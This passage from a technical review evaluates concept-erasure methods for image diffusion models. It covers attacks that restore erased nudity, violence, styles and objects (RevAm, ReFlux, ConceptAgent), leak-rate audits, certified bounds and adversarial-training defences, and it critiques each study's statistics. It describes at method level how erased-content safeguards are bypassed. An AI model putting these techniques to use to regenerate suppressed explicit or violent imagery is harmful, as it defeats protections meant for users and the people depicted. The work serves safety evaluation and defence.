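RevAm succeeds more often than the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk on all five erased models, and Gao and colleagues report that it takes 2.4 minutes per prompt, compared with over 30 for UnlearnDiffAtk. But it also raises the unedited model's rate of nudity from 44% to 100%. Much of its effect is therefore to make nudity more likely on prompts that often don't produce it, so the attack success rate doesn't isolate failures of erasure. The clearest example is EAP, whose model has no measurable protection to break because it produces nudity as often as the unedited model before any attack.

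Comparing ESD-1 with the unedited model under the same attack is more informative. ESD-1 lowers the rate by 23 percentage points without an attack but by less than 5 under RevAm, so most of the protection is lost. However, the unedited model's rate is at the ceiling under RevAm, and a weaker attack might leave a wider gap. The violence results are similar, and there the rates stay below the ceiling. RevAm raises the rate from 65.5% to 91.5% for the unedited model and from 54.9% to 86.8% for ESD-1, narrowing the gap from about 11 points to 5.

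Repeated attempts also complicate these figures. RevAm can generate up to 45 images while it learns to attack a single prompt, and Gao and colleagues don't say whether one success among them counts as a successful attack. If each unattacked ESD-1 image had an independent 21.1% chance of showing nudity, generating 13 images per prompt would produce at least one with nudity for 95.4% of prompts, which matches RevAm's success rate. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so retries without an attack would do worse, but a fair comparison should still give the unattacked model as many attempts as RevAm.

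One ablation, on celebrity faces, suggests that reinforcement learning does contribute. The attack took an average of 2.4 rounds to pass a recognition threshold with it and 8.2 without it.

Results for other concepts vary widely. For ten everyday entities such as cars and towers, the attack raised CLIP classification from 25% to 97% against EraseAnything. For Van Gogh's style, it raised the share of images that a classifier ranked first as Van Gogh from 0% to 12% against EraseAnything and from 0% to 6% against ESD. Gao and colleagues prefer to count an image if the style is among the classifier's top three predictions, which gives 32% for EraseAnything and 28% for ESD. They don't report the unedited model's score on these prompts, so it is unclear whether the style is hard to recover or Flux rarely produces images that this classifier labels as Van Gogh.

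### ReFlux changes the weights

ReFlux, another attack on Flux, uses the velocity only in its training loss, although its designers call it "velocity-guided". Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, observed that erasure methods for Flux weaken the attention from the image to the erased word. ReFlux trains a small adapter to strengthen that attention again. The attacker loads the adapter onto the erased model before generating images (supplement to *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, 2026), then runs the ordinary sampler with an ordinary prompt.

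ReFlux changes how the network responds to text by changing its weights, so it belongs with the fine-tuning attacks rather than the sampling-trajectory attacks. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also classifies it as relearning through the model's parameters.

ReFlux's results are still relevant to RevAm's because the two papers share authors and report identical figures for the unattacked models and for UnlearnDiffAtk. Jiang and colleagues found that ReFlux raised the nudity rate from 21.1% to 86.2% for ESD-1 and from 44.0% to 100% for the unedited model. ReFlux was much less effective when Tae and colleagues tested it on their own set of erased Flux models. Their nudity rate, which counted only explicit nudity, stayed at 3.5% for ESD and rose from 10.2% to 17.2% for EraseAnything. The violence rate rose from 12.9% to 25.7% for ESD and from 27.0% to 39.3% for EraseAnything.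 Jiang and colleagues had reported violence rates under attack of 85.1% for ESD-1 and 79.6% for EraseAnything.

A stricter definition of nudity can't explain the whole difference, because the results also differ for violence, which both teams measured with the same classifier. UnlearnDiffAtk reached only 16.8% for violence against ESD, compared with 80.9% against ESD-1 in the earlier papers. Tae and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and they may have retrained the erased models or adapted the older attacks differently. The disagreement is still large enough that RevAm's figures need independent replication, ideally on the same erased weights.

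### Starting from a similar object

ConceptAgent intervenes once, then lets the remaining sampling steps run without further changes. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Whispers in the Noise*, start from a surrogate, a permitted object similar in shape and colour to the erased one. For a golf ball, this might be another white ball. They add noise to a simplified picture of the surrogate and let the erased model denoise the result.

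The attack relies on Sun and colleagues' argument that the prompt determines the image's content in the early sampling steps, while later steps depend more on what the image already contains. If so, erasure would act mainly in the early steps, and a sampling trajectory that started at a later step would escape most of its effect.

Their theoretical argument for this is weak. It rests on the claim that the prompt dominates as long as the guidance term is longer than the unprompted noise estimate. When the prompt changes the model's prediction of the finished latent, the noise estimate changes by $\sqrt{\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)}$ times as much. That factor is about 0.1 at $\alpha_t=0.01$, near the start of sampling, and 3 at $\alpha_t=0.9$, near the end. The guidance term therefore tends to be short in the early steps, where it would have to be long for the argument to work. The relative length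 of the two terms also doesn't measure which one determines the content, because most of the unprompted estimate is ordinary noise.

Their experiments switch between models partway through sampling. When the original model began an image with the prompt and then continued without text, the concept remained. When the erased model began the image and the original model continued it, the concept didn't return. The results are example images without success rates, but they fit the other evidence that an image's content becomes fixed partway through sampling.

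The completion tests by Lu and colleagues support the claim for only some erasure methods. The model edited with UCE often finished a concept that the original model had begun, but the model edited by gradient ascent almost never did, so an edit can evidently suppress a concept in late steps too. Sun and colleagues tested their attack on UCE, RECE and SPEED, which edits the weights under constraints meant to protect other concepts. They describe all three as disrupting the link between text and image, which is the kind of erasure that their account fits best.

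The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that an ImageNet classifier recognised as the erased object. GPT-5 chose the surrogates.

| Model | Golf ball | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| UCE | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| UCE, attacked | 79.5 | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECE, attacked | 77.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 |
| SPEED | 31.0 | 45.0 | 4.5 |
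| SPEED, attacked | 75.5 | 67.5 | 73.0 |

These rates are close to the unedited model's, but selection may account for part of them. ConceptAgent can produce 300 candidates from its surrogates, and a language model then ranks them and keeps the best. If each candidate had an independent 1% chance of showing the object, a set of 300 would contain at least one success 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues don't say whether every image they scored was selected this way, and the success rate before selection would show how much selection contributed. The paper also gives inconsistent results for a fourth object, a pistol. It lists the unattacked UCE model at 20% in two comparisons and 1% in another, although the comparisons differ only in the language model, which plays no part in unattacked generation.

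Sun and colleagues call their setting black-box because the attack uses no weights, gradients or internal activations. But the attacker must be able to supply an image, choose how much noise the service adds to it, and have the service denoise from there. Some image-to-image tools allow this, but text-only services don't. The service must also allow many requests, and the surrogates must get past any filters on input images.

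### Where the recovered concept comes from

An attack that makes a model generate an erased concept, such as a golf ball, may use information that the erasure left in the model or supply that information itself. Which of these happens depends on what the attack feeds into the sampler.

This objection applies most strongly to ConceptAgent, because its surrogate provides the shape and colours and its prompt describes details such as texture and material. A model that had never seen a golf ball might still draw a white sphere with dimples on request, and the classifier would probably accept it. Drawing the right species of fish from a picture of another fish takes more specific knowledge, so the tench result is somewhat stronger evidence. Classifying the surrogate pictures before the attack would show how closely they already resemble the erased concept.

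RevAm receives much less information about the erased concept. Its controller can use a score to identify which of its images came closest to a church, but the score contains no picture of one, and the controller can only re-weight two predictions that the erased model already makes. The Van Gogh results also suggest that a reward isn't enough to produce every concept. The style classifier's score was part of the training signal, but the classifier still rarely recognized the style in the attack's images.

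For nudity, violence, styles and objects, the detector that measures RevAm's success also contributes to the reward, so the controller may learn to trigger the detector without generating the concept properly. The celebrity ablation eases this concern a little, because training with only the reward from a language model gave a recognition score of 94.1, almost the same as the 94.3 from both rewards. A simple improvement would be to score the other categories with a detector not used in training.

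Concept arithmetic supplies only words, with no outside visual information. But a model that can generate horses and stripes might be able to combine them into a zebra, so even this attack can't fully distinguish a concept the model has retained from one it assembles out of others.

None of these experiments applies the same steering to a model that never learned the concept, a control that would settle the question. The untrained network that Xiang and colleagues used to check inversion would be a poor substitute because it can't generate a picture of anything. The model edited by gradient ascent is closer. It resisted classifier guidance in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but it had once learned the concept, and the edit had damaged it in other ways.

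As with inversion, a control would need two models that differ only in whether their training data included churches. Both should draw houses, towers and other buildings equally well. The experimenter would erase churches from the model that had learned them, then attack both models with the same prompts, surrogates, rewards and number of tries. If steering produced churches in 90% of images from the erased model and 5% from the model that never learned them, most of the recovered ability must have survived the erasure. If both reached 90%, the attack would show that steering can make a capable model draw churches even if it never learned them.

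Smaller models would make the experiment practical, as in the handwritten-digit test by Pham and colleagues. With an existing large model, an experimenter could choose a distinctive building completed after the training data were collected and train a detector to recognise it. How often steering produced that building would give an estimate of how much an attack can supply by itself, although one unfamiliar building might be much easier or harder to generate than a whole category such as churches.

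## Measuring how often an erased concept returns

A leak rate estimates a model's remaining ability to generate an erased concept, without any contribution from an attack. But the estimate applies only to the prompts tested, and counting can't distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a billion. Least-action auditing is meant to provide more information by measuring how hard someone would have to push the sampler to make the concept appear.

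### Leak rates and exact intervals

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tested a set of Stable Diffusion 1.4 models from which a concept had been erased. Zhu generated 1,500 images from each model, using random seeds, deterministic DDIM sampling and prompts that named the erased concept, then used detectors to count the images that showed the concept.

If every image has the same chance $p$ of showing the concept, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses this distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve, which is why statisticians call it exact. After $k$ hits, the limits of the 95% interval solve

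$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid p_{\text{low}})=0.025,\qquad \Pr(X\le k\mid p_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of hits in a fresh set of 1,500 images. The UCE model with nudity erased had 246 hits, or 16.4%, which gives an interval from 14.6% to 18.4%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) had already used the upper limit to bound leaks from language models.

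With zero hits, the upper limit is 0.25%, the solution of $(1-p)^{1500}=0.025$. Someone who needs only an upper limit can replace 0.025 with 0.05 and get 0.2%, which is about 3 divided by the number of samples. The RECE model with golf balls erased had zero hits, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 400 images made under the same conditions would trigger the detector. A million such images could still include up to 2,500 hits. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for side effects that were not seen in a trial, and advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them.

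The confidence interval accounts for variation between random seeds, but not for detector errors or the choice of prompts. Zhu's nudity test used only four prompts. Zhu calculates that if NudeNet recognises 90% to 98% of nude images and correctly classifies 95% to 99% of the others as not nude, the true rate is between 12.3% and 17.3% for UCE and between 0% and 0.45% for RECE. The 21 images flagged for RECE could therefore all be false positives, even though the exact confidence interval excludes zero.

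The table gives nudity leak rates as percentages. The second detector classifies the whole image, and the I2P column covers the benchmark's 931 sexual-category prompts.

| Model | NudeNet, explicit prompts (95% interval) | Second detector, same images | NudeNet, I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.2 (86.5–89.8) | 44.3 | 19.7 |
| SLD | 85.5 (83.7–87.3) | 43.1 | 14.1 |
| UCE | 16.4 (14.6–18.4) | 20.2 | 9.9 |
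| ESD | 9.8 (8.3–11.4) | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| RECE | 1.4 (0.9–2.1) | – | 1.4 |

The two detectors rank the methods in the same order but give different rates. SLD probably has a small effect, since its rate differs from the rate with no erasure by 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Zhu calls SLD statistically indistinguishable from no erasure, but overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are equal.

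SLD produces the erased concept six times as often with explicit prompts as with I2P prompts. Most of this increase comes from the prompts themselves, since the unedited model's rate also rises 4.5-fold and ESD's rises fivefold. Zhu, however, takes the increase as a sign that SLD's suppression works only near the prompts it was tuned for, and describes the weight edits as stable. SLD's loss of effectiveness is clearer in the share of the unedited model's hits it prevents, which is 28% on I2P and only 3% on the explicit prompts.

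The object results are harder to reconcile with earlier work. In Zhu's tests, the UCE models still produced churches in 85.9% of images and garbage trucks in 76.7%, while Sun and colleagues found garbage trucks in 0.5% of images from their UCE model. Zhu's counting rule is more lenient, since an image counts if the object is among the classifier's top five predictions, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Zhu computed the UCE edits for this study, and they may be weaker than other teams' versions.

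### Probability as a steering cost

Let $E$ be the event that the finished image shows the erased concept. Zhu calls $-\log P(E)$ the barrier. A probability of 1.4% corresponds to a barrier of 4.3 nats, and one in a million to 13.8 nats. Without steering, a concept with a barrier of $B$ nats appears about once in $e^B$ attempts.

The barrier is also a cost of control. Suppose someone adds a push $u_t$ to each step of a stochastic sampler, measured in units of the sampler's own noise. This changes the distribution of trajectories from $P$ to $Q^u$, and the path divergence between them is half the expected sum of squared pushes. For a sampler that starts from a fixed point, the identity is

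$$-\log P(E)=\min_{u:\;Q^u(E)=1}\mathrm{KL}(Q^u\,\|\,P)=\min_{u:\;Q^u(E)=1}\mathbb{E}_{Q^u}\!\left[\tfrac12\int\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt\right]$$

The minimum runs over all controls that make the concept appear every time.

To see why it holds, let $P^*$ be the distribution of the model's ordinary trajectories given that they end in $E$. Its density is $P$ divided by $P(E)$ on those trajectories and zero elsewhere. Any distribution $Q$ that always ends in $E$ then satisfies

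$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P^*)-\log P(E)$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q=P^*$. The smallest control therefore reproduces the trajectories the model follows in the rare cases where it draws the concept without any control. *Representation formula for the entropy and functional inequalities* (2010) proves a result behind the Boué–Dupuis formula, and it follows that a control can bring $Q$ as close to $P^*$ as desired.

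In the random walk of fifty steps from the theory section, the chance of ending at least 3 standard deviations above the mean is 0.135%, so the barrier is 6.6 nats. Shifting every step by 0.42 moves the average endpoint to the threshold and takes 4.5 nats, but half the walks still end below it. Making every walk reach the threshold requires a larger shift whenever the noise has moved the walk down, and this takes at least 6.6 nats.

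The size of any control that always succeeds is an upper limit on the barrier, because a smaller one may also always succeed. Hartmann, Kebiri and colleagues derive this inequality for rare events in general in *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019). Direct sampling gives a lower limit. If a model has zero hits in 1,500 samples, its leak rate is below 0.25%, so its barrier is at least 6.0 nats for those prompts and that sampler.

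### The practical estimate

Finding the best possible control for an image model is out of reach, so Zhu searches for a good one by gradient descent:

$$\Delta S=\min_u\left[\tfrac12\sum_t\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,\Delta t+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\;\tau-h(x_0)\big)\right]$$

Here $h(x_0)$ is a detector's score for the finished image, $\tau$ is the score that counts as success, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a score below $\tau$. The optimiser adjusts one push per sampling step and leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. If a slight push is enough to make a church appear, the estimate is low.

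If CLIP is the only detector, the optimiser can find an image that CLIP scores as a church although it doesn't look like one. Zhu therefore adds a second detector, DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, to check whether the image resembles reference pictures of the concept. The score is the lower of the two detectors' margins, so a high margin on one can't make up for a low margin on the other. Networks trained in different ways are less likely to make the same mistake, but the optimiser receives gradients from both, so it could still find images that both misclassify.

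The search gets its information about the concept from the detectors and the prompt. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead take directions from the original model and push the erased model's activations along them.

The estimate differs from the barrier in the identity because Zhu computes it on deterministic DDIM with fixed starting noise. Suppose 1% of starting noises lead to a church, so the barrier is 4.6 nats. The main comparisons use three starting noises per model, and probably none is in that 1%. The estimate then measures how hard the optimiser has to push those three trajectories to reach a church. This depends on how far typical trajectories pass from the concept, which need not match how often a trajectory reaches it.

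The size of the estimates confirms the mismatch. RECE's estimate for nudity is 224.5 nats, which as a probability would be about 1 in $10^{97}$, but the detector flags 1.4% of RECE's images. Zhu acknowledges that the estimates aren't calibrated for Stable Diffusion and claims only that they rank models correctly.

For a sampler without noise, the estimate isn't necessarily an upper limit on the barrier, although Zhu also describes it as one. In the random walk, a push that reaches the threshold with the noise switched off requires 4.5 nats, less than the barrier of 6.6.

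Two checks support the ranking, though neither is demanding. In a two-dimensional diffusion model with known probabilities, the estimates ranked the events correctly. On unedited Stable Diffusion, Zhu raised the score an image needed to count as a Van Gogh through seven levels, and the estimate rose each time. This second check would be difficult to fail, because a stricter threshold on the same score can hardly be easier to reach.

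### Predicting leaks

For nudity, methods with higher estimates have lower leak rates. SLD has an estimate near zero and a leak rate of 85.5%, UCE has 3.9 nats and 16.4%, ESD has 75.5 nats and 9.8%, and RECE has 224.5 nats and 1.4%. Across 18 concept-method pairs, covering nudity and five objects, the rank correlation between estimate and leak rate is −0.76. Different detectors measured the leaks, so the agreement doesn't come from a shared detector.

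The table compares UCE and RECE on the objects for which Zhu reports both estimates, in nats, with leak rates as percentages.

| Concept | UCE estimate | UCE leak rate | RECE estimate | RECE leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 75.9 | 85.9 | 279.4 | 7.0 |
| Garbage truck | 90.0 | 76.7 | 268.7 | 1.3 |
| Parachute | 156.3 | 21.4 | 283.8 | 1.3 |

RECE has the higher estimate and the lower leak rate every time. An estimate means little, though, unless you know which concept was erased. UCE's model for churches and ESD's model for nudity both have estimates of about 76 nats, but their leak rates are 85.9% and 9.8%.

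Zhu therefore puts most weight on comparisons within a concept, where the method with the higher estimate leaks less in all 18 cases. Eleven of these comparisons involve SLD, which leaks almost as much as the unedited model, so any measure that detects this would be enough to rank those pairs correctly. The estimate also ranks the other seven pairs correctly. Four of them compare RECE with UCE on objects, and three compare RECE, ESD and UCE with one another on nudity.

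A random ordering would get all seven right once in 96 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But someone who assumed that RECE always beats ESD and ESD always beats UCE would also get all seven right. The result therefore rests on comparisons among three methods, and it doesn't test whether the audit can distinguish a good ESD model from a bad one.

The distance an edit moves the weights in the cross-attention layers predicts almost as well as the estimate and takes much less computation. When Zhu predicted each concept from the others, this distance put 18 of 19 pairs in the right order, compared with 18 of 18 for the estimate. Calculating the distance requires the original model, and the result is always zero for SLD. The audit's main practical advantage may be that it works without the original weights.

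Nearly all the effort in the optimised pushes falls in the early, noisy steps. A parachute erased with UCE still appeared every time without the later half of the pushes, but only a third of the time without the earlier half. A church erased with RECE did not appear when either half was removed. This fits the completion tests by Lu and colleagues, in which UCE's model often finished what the original model had begun. Part of the pattern may come from how Zhu defines the cost, since a push of a given cost changes the noise estimate more when the latent is noisy.

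### Repairing erased models

Zhu also used the audit to repair erased models. The repair learns text embeddings that reproduce the images the optimiser reached and the images the detector flagged during ordinary sampling. It then applies a UCE edit to those embeddings. Zhu used separate seeds to find the embeddings, tune the repair and measure the result.

The table gives leak rates in percent, each from 1,500 new images. The controls apply the same kind of edit to other directions.

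| Edit applied to the erased model | UCE, nudity | RECE, church |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 7.1 |
| Embeddings from the audit | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Ten random directions | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| The concept's name again | 7.1 | 28.5 |
| One adversarial embedding | 87.2 | 9.5 |

For nudity, random directions remove 91% of the leaks, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the audit. UCE's edit was evidently easy to strengthen. The audit's embeddings still do better, with zero hits compared with 21 for random directions, a difference too large to be chance.

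For churches, random directions did not reduce the leak rate measured by the main detector. Zhu says that they increase it, but the rise from 7.1% to 8.8% could be due to chance. With a second classifier, the measured rate fell from 6.5% to 3.1% for random directions and to 1.2% for the audit's embeddings. The audit's embeddings performed best by both detectors. They also did far better for golf balls by the main detector, leaving 4.1% of UCE's roughly 81% leak rate, while random directions left 53.8%.

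The comparison somewhat favours the audit, because Zhu tuned the settings for the audit's embeddings and then used the same settings for the controls. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two sources of images. If the flagged samples alone would have been enough for the repair, the steering cost wasn't needed. Repeating the repair with only those samples would settle this.

The church repair also missed two of the four targets Zhu set in advance. The upper limit on its leak rate was 3.0%, against a target of below 2%, and the FID between unrelated images before and after the repair was 89, against a target of at most 46. A gentler version reached a similar leak rate with an FID of 61. Another version lowered the leak rate to 1 image in 1,500 but had an FID of 288.

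### Limits of the estimate

A low estimate is good evidence that an erased concept is easy to bring back, provided the resulting image clearly shows the concept. A high estimate doesn't prove that the concept is hard to bring back, because the optimiser may have stopped too early or missed an easier way. The optimiser satisfied both detectors for all eight UCE models tested this way, but for only two of five ESD models and one of three RECE models. For the other models, the recorded estimate comes from a failed attempt.

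More optimisation lowers the estimates considerably. When Zhu increased the number of rounds from 60 to 150, the estimate fell from 240 to 146 nats for RECE on churches, from 249 to 122 for RECE on garbage trucks and from 250 to 143 for UCE on parachutes. The ranking also changes, although Zhu says it stays the same. The church model has the lowest estimate of the three at 60 rounds and the highest at 150. The initial differences were small enough to be noise, and comparisons within one concept may be more stable. However, the earlier table gives an estimate of 156 nats for the same parachute model, apparently also after 60 rounds. The 94-nat gap between the two parachute estimates is much larger than the variation of 8 to 38 nats that Zhu reports between restarts.

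A high estimate also doesn't rule out vulnerability to prompt attacks. Across 31 erased models, those that better resisted steering also tended to better resist prompt attacks, but Zhu found models that scored high on the steering audit and still failed against a text attack. The audit keeps the prompt fixed, so it can miss failures that occur when the text changes.

The main tests all use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhu repeated the church and parachute tests on a smaller, distilled version with the same autoencoder, and UCE again raised the estimate and lowered the leak rate. Flux and other rectified-flow models need a new definition because their samplers add no noise, which makes the path divergence of any push infinite. Zhu suggests either adding a little noise or measuring changes to the starting noise instead. The second option would also suit deterministic DDIM. It preserves the identity,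 since $P(E)$ for a deterministic sampler is the share of starting noises that lead to the concept, and the least divergence needed to draw only from those is still $-\log P(E)$.

### Certified bounds on unlearning

In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) derive a bound that holds with a stated confidence for prompts near the erased concept. Such a bound avoids the problem of an optimiser stopping too early. They tested six erasure methods on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, two models that generate images in a few steps.

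Their procedure takes the text embedding of a prompt about the concept and moves it along a direction that a simple classifier associates with that concept. A text classifier checks whether the new embedding still expresses the concept. If it does, the erased model generates an image from random noise and an image classifier looks for the concept. With 99% confidence, the true leak rate $p$ satisfies

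$$p\le \hat p_{\text{text}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_{\text{text}}+\hat e_{\text{image}}+\text{sampling margins}$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of embeddings that the text classifier rejects, all of which the bound conservatively counts as leaks. $\hat p_{\text{image}}$ is the share of images in which the image classifier finds the concept, and the $\hat e$ terms are the two classifiers' error rates. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ independent trials to keep the sampling error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. A margin of 1.5 percentage points on the image rate requires about 12,270 images.

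For violence on the unedited SDXL-Turbo, the terms are 26.8%, 15.8%, 13.4%, 13.7% and 4.0%, which add up to a bound of 73.7%. Only about a fifth of that comes from images in which the classifier found violence. Mansi and colleagues report that their bounds exceed the success rates of three prompt attacks in 32 of 36 cases, and conclude that attacks miss substantial leakage. But an upper bound can be high because it is loose, so these results show only that the attacks could be missing leakage.

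Some of the reported bounds also look lower than the formula should give. Mansi and colleagues give average accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1% for the two classifiers on SD-Turbo, so the error terms and margins should add about 17 percentage points to each bound. Yet the bound for UCE on artistic styles is 5.1%. Either the classifiers were almost perfect on those styles or the table leaves out part of the error.

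The guarantee also assumes that the classifiers' error rates carry over to images from the erased models, which may look unlike the validation images. The trials must also be independent, and Mansi and colleagues obtain most of them by moving the embeddings of about 600 prompts by many different distances. This approach is valid for the average over those prompts but doesn't extend to other prompts.

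The bound is an average over random embeddings, so it doesn't limit an attacker who searches for the worst one. Prompt attacks exceeded it in the remaining four cases, three of them involving MACE, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the attacks chose their prompts. Mansi and colleagues note that many of the successful prompts were nearly meaningless strings that their search direction could have missed.

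The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who picks the starting noise or changes the intermediate states, because it assumes that the sampler draws its noise at random. A useful bound for such an attacker would have to limit what they may change, since an idealised deterministic sampler can produce any image from the right starting noise.

A leak rate does give a bound for a limited attacker. Suppose the attacker may change the distribution of trajectories, including the starting noise, by at most $K$ nats. If $p$ is the leak rate without interference and $q$ is the rate under attack, then

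$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K$$

When the concept appears in none of 1,500 samples, $p$ is at most 0.25%, so an attacker limited to 1 nat could raise the rate to no more than about 26%. At 6 nats, the bound no longer rules out any rate. An attacker who supplies one hand-made starting noise exceeds any finite limit in nats.

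## Tests of defences that retrain the model

Zhu's repair starts from failures found by auditing a finished model. Other defences look for failures during training by varying the prompt, the starting noise or the states of the sampling trajectory. A model can resist every known prompt attack and still generate the erased concept when someone changes the trajectory, so defences need separate tests against prompt attacks and trajectory attacks.

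### Adversarial training on prompts

AdvUnlearn and STEREO alternate between attacking the model and repairing it. The attack step keeps the weights fixed and searches for a prompt or text embedding $c'$ that makes the model draw the erased concept. The repair step then updates the weights so that this input stops working. In symbols, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{c'}\,\ell(\theta,c')$$

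where $\ell$ is high when the model still draws the concept from $c'$. For example, if the word "church" no longer works, the search may find an embedding that the model treats much like "chapel", and the next update blocks that one too.

AdvUnlearn updates the text encoder, while STEREO updates the noise predictor and uses textual inversion for its searches. In *VISUALERASE*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed one STEREO run at 30 minutes. The run had two rounds, each with 200 erasure updates and 3,000 textual-inversion updates, and ended with 200 final updates after both rounds.

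How well these defences work seems to depend on the attack. UnlearnDiffAtk almost never recovered Van Gogh's style from the AdvUnlearn or STEREO models. Textual inversion recovered it in 44% of cases from the AdvUnlearn model, but in only 4% from the STEREO model, which was trained against that attack.

Both methods also affect other images. Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, report that AdvUnlearn took 24 hours to train, raised FID from 18.9 to 21.6 and lowered the CLIP score from 26.4 to 24.8. Xiang and colleagues measured a rise in FID from 14.0 to 18.3 when STEREO erased Taylor Swift's face.

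The noise predictor receives a latent and a text embedding, but the searches in STEREO and AdvUnlearn change only the text, so they aren't guaranteed to cover altered intermediate states. New prompts do lead the sampler to new latents, which may help explain why STEREO held up well under noise injection and under partial completion after five steps. But the search may never pair a half-formed church with an empty prompt, as an inversion attack can. AdvUnlearn has a further weakness because it retrains the text encoder, which never receives the latent and can't respond to changes in it. Someone with the weights could also replace the retrained encoder with the original.

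### Training on whole trajectories

EraseFlow, the method that Kusumba and colleagues propose, trains on sampling trajectories instead of separate noise predictions. Its loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to a reward. For a diffusion sampler, the condition known as trajectory balance is

$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}=R(x_0)$$

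Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of each denoising step given prompt $c$, $q$ is the probability of the corresponding noise-adding step, $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward, and $R(x_0)$ is the reward for the finished image.

To erase churches, EraseFlow might use "house" as its anchor. It samples a trajectory $x^*_T,\dots,x^*_0$ with the prompt "house", then calculates how probable the same steps would be with the prompt "church". Every anchor trajectory gets the same reward $\beta$, so the method needs no image classifier. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

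$$\Big(\log Z+\sum_t\log p_\theta(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c)-\log\beta-\sum_t\log q(x^*_t\mid x^*_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

Training updates the diffusion model and $Z$ together. To save memory, it uses only 20 steps of each trajectory: ten of the first 40 and all of the last ten.

Kusumba and colleagues offer a proof that this method can erase a concept completely. They assume that the loss reaches zero and that the original model satisfies trajectory balance for the anchor. Under these assumptions, the erased model given "church" takes every step with the same probabilities as the original model given "house".

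These assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Under trajectory balance, an image's probability is proportional to its reward. A constant reward would therefore make every image equally probable, including pure static, but a model prompted for a house is far more likely to generate a house than static. Training for 20 iterations is also unlikely to bring the loss to zero on every trajectory.

Even if the proof's conclusion held, a trajectory attack could still work. Given a partly denoised image of a church, the erased model would do what the original model does when prompted for a house, and the original might well finish the church. The proof also covers only the prompt used in the loss, so it doesn't apply to an attack with an empty prompt.

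EraseFlow does better in tests with prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from its model in 33.9% of cases, compared with 78.8% for ESD and 16.9% for AdvUnlearn. EraseFlow's training took 2.8 minutes, FID improved slightly and the CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 25.7. For two painters' styles, the gain over ESD was small. The average similarity to the painter's style was 65.4 for EraseFlow, 68.5 for ESD and 47.3 for AdvUnlearn.

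Combining EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn lowered the nudity rate to 1.42%. Nearly all the other rates in that comparison correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 118, but 1.42% doesn't, so the combined model may have been tested on a different set.

*GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that for rectified-flow models, EraseFlow's loss comes close to ordinary velocity matching. Samplers for these models add no noise, so the noise-adding step has no useful probability, and EraseFlow's version for them sets $\log q$ to zero. The loss is then the square of $\sum\log p_\theta+\log Z-\log\beta$. In practice $\beta$ is so large that this sum stays negative during training, so reducing its square always means making the anchor's steps more probable. *GEM* therefore drops $Z$, $\beta$ and the square, and maximises $\sum\log p_\theta$ directly.

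They then treat each step as a Gaussian with mean $x^*_t-\Delta_t v_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, which turns the log-probability into a squared error:

$$-\log p_\theta(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c)=\frac{\Delta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x^*_t,t,c)-v^*_t\big\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

Here $v^*_t=(x^*_t-x^*_{t-1})/\Delta_t$ is the velocity that the anchor trajectory followed. The model learns to respond to "church" with the velocity for "house", much as in AC, except that training follows the whole trajectory.

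The Gaussian is an approximation, since a deterministic step has no variance and $\sigma_t$ must come from outside the sampler. It seems good enough in practice. On three sets of nudity prompts, the original loss left rates of 9.8%, 36.7% and 42.5% on FLUX.1 [dev], and velocity matching left 8.5%, 36.3% and 44.9%. All three differences are within two standard deviations of run-to-run variation.

GEM itself adds a push away from the erased concept. Let $d_+$ be the distance from the edited model's velocity to the original's velocity for the anchor, and $d_-$ the distance to the original's velocity for the erased concept. Training minimises

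$$\max(0,\;d_+-\eta\,d_-)$$

over the first five or ten steps of trajectories that begin with the erased concept's prompt. It updates only a small adapter. With $\eta=1$, the value used for nudity, the loss reaches zero as soon as the velocity is as close to "house" as to "church". Half of the original difference can then remain at that step, and concept arithmetic exploits leftovers of this kind.

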